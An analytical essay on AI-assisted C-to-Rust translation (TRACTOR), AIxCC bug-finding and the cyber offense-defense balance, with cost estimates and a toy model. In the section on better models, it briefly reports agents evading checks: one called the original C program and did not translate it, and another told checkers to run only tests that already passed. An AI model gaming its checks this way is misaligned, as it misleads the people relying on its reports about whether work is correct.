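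The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these, the check had never compared the original program and its translation on an input that would have exposed the problem. One system, VERT, translated a function that computes hexagonal numbers. Given 3, the function should return 15, but the Rust version returned 9. VERT's records show that the function passed both a fuzzer and a model checker, a tool meant to cover every input within set limits. In the released version, the model checker never reached the line that compared the answers.

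TRACTOR's researchers had this problem too. Hassnain tested 149 of ACTOR's translations and found defects in 36, of which 26 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Many were minor. In 14 of the 26, the only problem was that Rust and C differ on what counts as a number, for example whether a space is allowed before "12". Another of the eleven systems, whose authors include two of ForCLift's leaders, had accepted a poker program in which a placeholder function returned "true" for every card. The test had printed the failure, but the system checked only the exit code, which indicated success.

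The true number of defects is probably higher. Hassnain planted errors in translations to test his own tests, which caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. As with AIxCC's wrong patches, a translation can pass the available tests and still be wrong.

### Flaws that Rust leaves in place

Even a perfect translation into Rust would leave many vulnerabilities for attackers to exploit. Of the 63 flaws planted for AIxCC's final, 23 were in Java, which is already memory-safe. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 (17.3%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026 up to mid-November.

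This is far below 70%, but the two figures describe different software. Wallach's comes from huge systems such as Windows and Chrome. Curl is much smaller, and years of fuzzing may already have removed many of its memory errors. The benefit of translation probably varies widely between projects, and 70% is a poor guide to any particular one. One of Stenberg's readers replied that even 17.3% sounded like a good reason to switch.

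Wallach warns that a buggy parser is dangerous in any language, including Rust, because programs make security decisions based on its output. A translator may also preserve such bugs on purpose. ACTOR's prompt for libraries tells the agent not to fix mistakes in the C code, because correcting them can break other programs that rely on the existing behavior. Translated code would therefore still need the kind of bug-finding that AIxCC paid for. The case for TRACTOR is that bug-finding tools would have one fewer large class of flaws to look for.

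### Whether maintainers will switch

Two AI-assisted rewrites of curl in Rust appeared in 2026. One cost $8,600, according to its developers, and Stenberg counted 185,000 lines of C turned into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. That is less than five cents per line of C, compared with $1,000 in Wallach's estimate. Even if a dependable version cost a hundred times as much, it would be less than $5 per line.

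Stenberg was amused by the rewrites but not tempted by them. He says agents could translate curl because models had trained on its code for years and could check their work against thousands of existing tests. While the agents were translating, curl's developers made more than 200 bug fixes that neither rewrite has, and fixed a few vulnerabilities. He says writing the code once "was never the big deal", and he thinks people use curl because a community keeps improving it and has kept its interface stable for decades.

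Wallach agrees that TRACTOR has to do more than produce Rust. It also has to provide enough evidence to convince a team to abandon its old C code, which he calls "a high bar". Old projects often lack good tests, and if the code is the only specification, it isn't obvious what an equivalent translation would be.

Evidence of equivalence wouldn't fully answer Stenberg's objection, though, because even a perfect copy of curl would be out of date within a day. He acknowledges that the rewriters could translate curl's changes as they arrive, about eleven a day. Translation that takes little effort makes that feasible, but somebody would have to do it indefinitely and earn users' trust.

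Stable libraries are a better place to start, especially when the new version can replace the old one without changes elsewhere. This is why the laboratory's insistence on C-compatible interfaces makes sense, even though it forces some unsafe code into the result. Google could also decide for itself to replace giflib, a library it used. A project like curl, whose active maintainers don't want a rewrite, is about the hardest case.

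### Whether better models make TRACTOR unnecessary

Wallach asks in his slides whether the world still needs TRACTOR now that language models are "increasingly amazing". The program is becoming less necessary for building translators. ACTOR, the only system to come close on libgit2, consists mainly of instructions to commercial coding agents. Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of better models have come out since, so a team starting today would probably do better with less effort.

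A good model still needs outside checks. GPT-5.4 passed 154 of the 338 TRACTOR cases when Schesch and Ernst asked it to translate each project in one go, and 244 when it ran inside ACTOR and could test its work. Agents may also evade the checks. When Wang and colleagues tried to translate their largest interpreter without the feature-by-feature method, one agent called the original C program instead of translating it. In a second attempt, the lead agent told the checkers to run only the tests that already passed.

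Models can help produce the evidence too. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries. In the median library, the tests covered 91% of the code's branches and cost about $4. They guided translation as well as expert-written tests did. But Hassnain's 26 faulty ACTOR translations passed even the laboratory's hidden tests, so more tests of the same kind may not persuade a cautious maintainer. Of TRACTOR's parts, better models are least likely to replace its independent testing and its work on proving equivalence, in ForCLift and CLEAR.

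## Does AI-driven code hardening favor the defender?

Bradley and Sastry make the fullest case that AI-driven code hardening favors the defender in *The Great Refactor*, an essay that the think tank IFP published in August 2025. They propose spending $100 million over five years to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust. A new nonprofit would choose libraries that many programs depend on but few people maintain. They see this as a complement to TRACTOR, through which DARPA pays for better translation methods. The nonprofit would apply the best methods available and get people to use the results.

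Bradley and Sastry's argument is mostly about labor. Engineers already know how to make software much safer, but most open-source projects can't afford to hire them. Bradley and Sastry think AI could make this work cheap enough to shift the offense-defense balance toward defenders, and they want the project to lay the basis for "defense-dominant cybersecurity". They leave a full analysis of the balance to others.

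### The $2 billion estimate

Bradley and Sastry expect the project to save $2 billion. They assume that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, and that 70% of flaws are memory errors. The saving from each memory flaw avoided is then:

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

To save $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory flaws, or 0.7 per 1,000 lines of code. The essay assumes that memory errors are 70% of all flaws, which implies about one flaw of any kind per 1,000 lines. The essay never states this density, though it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

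Curl provides a rough check on that density, which implies about 137 memory flaws in its 185,000 lines of C. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of the flaws that curl confirmed in 2026, about a tenth as many. Curl may have more memory flaws that nobody has found, and neglected libraries probably have more per line. But even at curl's 2026 rate, 100 million lines would contain about 7,600 memory flaws, and removing them would save around $200 million if people install the translations. That is a tenth of the advertised figure but still twice the project's cost.

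The staffing plan is harder to defend. The budget sets aside $5 million for AI services, or five cents a line, which is consistent with what the curl rewrites cost. But it pays for only 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations, so each would have to cover more than 5,000 lines of C every working day for five years. Nobody can review code at that pace, so software would have to do nearly all the checking, and the checks built into existing translators have accepted many faulty translations. Bradley and Sastry themselves call human review the main bottleneck.

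### Others who prefer prevention to patching

Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) argue in their Atlantic Council report, *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States*, that companies whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the whole country should go further than Rust and use formal methods. They recommend memory-safe languages as a first step for those that can't yet afford formal methods. They say widespread use of TRACTOR would be "a significant step", and they recommend AIxCC's tools for the interim.

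Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson make a similar argument, summarized in NYU Tandon's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*. They say that AI can now carry out attacks for less than a dollar and that neither guardrails nor automated patching will be enough to stop them. They want developers to use memory-safe languages, sandboxing and formal verification from the start.

Bradley and Sastry don't use the term "differential technological development", though they make the same basic argument. Kramer and colleagues base their argument on national defense, and Cappos and Johnson base theirs on durability. Buterin uses a version of the term, but for cyber defense in general. Applying it to TRACTOR or AIxCC is therefore an interpretation, though a fairly natural one.

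### Why better tools may help attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its model, a system has a fixed number of unknown flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use a flaw as a zero-day only if the defender hasn't also found it.

When the attacker and defender both put little effort into looking for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. But the supply of flaws is finite, so once the defender has found most of them, few of the flaws the attacker finds are still usable, and more effort on both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions, where the defender's line has gaps until its army is large enough to fill them.

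Their model assumes that a flaw the defender finds is no longer a threat. The following toy model, which is an illustration and not a forecast, drops that assumption. Suppose there are N flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. Fixes for a share d of the defender's finds reach the systems that people actually use. The attacker finds N × p flaws, and the chance that any one of them has been fixed is p × d, which leaves:

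flaws open to attack = N × p × (1 − p × d)

With 100 flaws, the results are:

| Share each side finds (p) | All fixes installed (d = 1) | 90% installed (d = 0.9) | Half installed (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |

If every fix reaches every system, better tools help the defender only once each side finds more than half of the flaws. If only half of the fixes do, every improvement in the tools gives attackers more flaws to use. Even when 90% do, tools that find nearly every flaw leave almost twice as many open to attackers as tools that find very few.

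Bug-finding tools like AIxCC's raise p, quite possibly for both sides. Translation lowers N, but only where people install the translated code. If memory errors are 70% of flaws and a translation removes them all, N falls from 100 to 30, and the 37.5 open flaws in the table fall to about 11. If memory errors are about 50% of flaws, a share that Kramer and colleagues take from recent analysis, about 19 flaws stay open. With Stenberg's figure of 17% for curl, about 31 do.

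The two sides may also find more of the same flaws than the model assumes. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools could increase this overlap, which would help defenders. But it wouldn't help much if many of the fixes were never installed. If both sides found the same 90 flaws and half of the fixes were installed, attackers could still use 45, compared with 49.5 in the table.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They expect automation to favor defense in the long run if defenders can find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Whether defenders can do so that quickly is uncertain now that AI writes so much new code.

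### Do bug-finding tools arm attackers equally?

Attackers can download AIxCC's systems as easily as defenders can. The systems also produce proofs of vulnerability, which are inputs that crash a program, and such an input is often the first step toward an attack.

Anthropic faced the same problem in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. WashU (2026) notes that such models make flaws easier to find and to patch. According to Steffenson, a portfolio manager at Idaho National Laboratory, Anthropic disclosed that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws across every major operating system and web browser. IBM, a participant, says it has hardened its own products and contributed fixes to open-source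 projects.

Restricting access to a model lets defenders find a larger share of flaws than attackers can, at least for a while. Suppose the toy model starts with 100 flaws, defenders find 90% of them, attackers find 50%, and half of the fixes reach users. Attackers would then have 27.5 unpatched flaws to exploit, compared with 49.5 if their tools were as good as the defenders'.

Defenders' head start is probably short. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed models by six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026), and no company can choose who uses a downloadable model.

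Epoch's review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. This is less reassuring for defenders than the reverse would be, because attackers need a working exploit, while defenders can use one to show that a flaw is urgent but don't need it.

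Cappos similarly says AI is "not quite as good" at patching flaws as at exploiting them, in the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). His view fits the many wrong patches in the AIxCC studies.

Even a correct patch can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report Google's finding that hackers use AI to work backward from patches to the underlying flaws. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) report that one of them used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from public descriptions of the flaws and the projects' change histories. A patch can also point to similar flaws nearby. Days after Microsoft patched its SharePoint software in 2025, Chinese state hackers were exploiting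 a related flaw that was still unpatched.

Defenders have some advantages. A company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and Google has used AI to catch a flaw in the SQLite database before release. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks used AI to find 75 flaws in its own products in one month. The magazine also reports that Google discovered what the company believes is the first zero-day exploit developed with AI.

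Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. For example, attackers choose when to strike, while defenders decide what software to run and can watch their own networks. Lohn concludes that the question of which side AI will help has no single answer.

TRACTOR favors the defender more than AIxCC does. An attacker has little use for a tool that turns C into safe Rust, but anyone who has the code can benefit from a tool that finds its flaws.

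### Fixes that never arrive

Murphy and Stone think the debate focuses too much on companies like Google. Most organizations run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many of the others have escaped harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so Murphy and Stone expect fewer of these businesses to escape harm in the future.

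WannaCry, malicious software that locked up hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, exploited a memory error in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch for the error two months before the attack. Murphy and Stone estimate the losses at more than $4 billion, twice what Bradley and Sastry hope to save with their project.

Equifax, a credit reporting agency, learned of a flaw in the web software Apache Struts in March 2017. It updated most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in that May and stayed for 76 days, taking records on about 148 million Americans. A faster patch wouldn't have fixed Equifax's reliance on its employees to know which software ran where.

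Murphy and Stone conclude that the speed of producing fixes isn't what limits most systems' security. If they are right, AIxCC automated a step that was rarely the slowest. Their argument applies less well to small open-source projects, whose maintainers often have more reports than they can handle.

AI could help with deployment too. Murphy and Stone think it could keep an accurate list of an organization's machines and software, which would probably have caught Equifax's forgotten application. But every company's network is different, so these tools are harder to install than a code checker, and the companies that need them most are the least able to install them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI will strengthen defenders only if government and industry act quickly to deploy it widely.

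Installing patches faster also risks outages. On November 17, 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patching that followed an October alert about flaws AI had helped find in PHP, a language that many websites run on. Some systems did "not come back up" as expected.

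Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month. The government saw no sign that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage. The NSA outage is the clearest case of hurried patching doing damage, but it is only one case. Still, an administrator who has seen a patch take down a network has a reason to wait before installing the next one.

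Translation also faces the deployment problem. Bradley and Sastry admit that their project would create safer libraries but wouldn't ensure that anyone updates to them. Replacing a whole library is also a bigger change than a one-line patch, and more likely to break something. Users who do switch should later have fewer emergency patches to install.

### Attackers can change methods

Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to move to other weaknesses as memory errors become rarer, and mention deceiving people as a common alternative. Some of the worst attacks have already succeeded without memory errors. Equifax's attackers exploited a flaw in software for building applications in Java, a memory-safe language, and other attackers exploited the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a Java library. Kramer and colleagues blame the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to panic buying of gasoline in the American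 South, on a remote-access account that lacked a second login step.

This weakens the case for translation but doesn't eliminate it. Attackers presumably use memory errors because they work well, so removing these errors should make attacks harder. Memory errors can also let malicious software spread by itself, as WannaCry did, while a deceptive email needs someone to fall for it. AI may reduce that difference by writing convincing messages to millions of people at once.

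Android is the best-known example of reducing memory errors. As Google moved to safer languages, their share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% in six years, which shows that prevention can work on a huge system. The dispute is about whether attackers who would have exploited those errors gave up or found another way in, and these figures don't measure that.

The objection is stronger for poorly defended organizations. Murphy and Stone find that attacks on them usually succeed because of human failures, such as late patches or accounts with too much access, rather than newly discovered flaws. Rewriting a library in Rust does little to stop an attacker who can already get in that way.

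### Will hardening come in time?

Bradley and Sastry want to finish before 2030. Android's improvement took six years at a company that had money and controlled its own code. Either schedule looks slow compared with a lead of six or seven months over downloadable models.

The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because much of the benefit could come early. Bradley and Sastry would start with parsers, as Wallach would, and with network software. Translation has also become much cheaper since they wrote. The curl rewrites of 2026 suggest that writing the Rust is no longer the slow part, though in 2025 Murphy and Stone could reasonably say that AI was worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

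Patching is quicker, but some attacks come before there is a patch. In *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026), the cybersecurity journalist Nicole Perlroth says AI has tripled the pace at which people find flaws, and that the average time to exploit one has fallen to minus seven days. If that is measured from the patch's release, attackers exploit a flaw on average a week before its patch comes out. That average may not be typical, since a few flaws that attackers used for months would pull it down. But where attackers do strike first, only preventing the flaw or limiting the damage would have helped.

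Machine-checked proofs might give defenders some of the benefits of translation sooner. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. If a proof can cover the existing code, maintainers don't have to learn Rust or replace their code with a translation.

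Formally verified software has withstood attack before. Kramer and colleagues report that when HACMS, DARPA's earlier formal-methods program, began, a team of hackers could remotely take over its systems. By the end, DARPA was confident enough to let the same team attack a helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board. The hackers failed, and the pilots couldn't tell whether they were flying with the verified software or without it.

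Anthropic's proofs are narrow. For one library, written for RISC-V chips, they show only that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Where Claude had to patch a library before it could prove anything, people running the old version still have the bug until they update.
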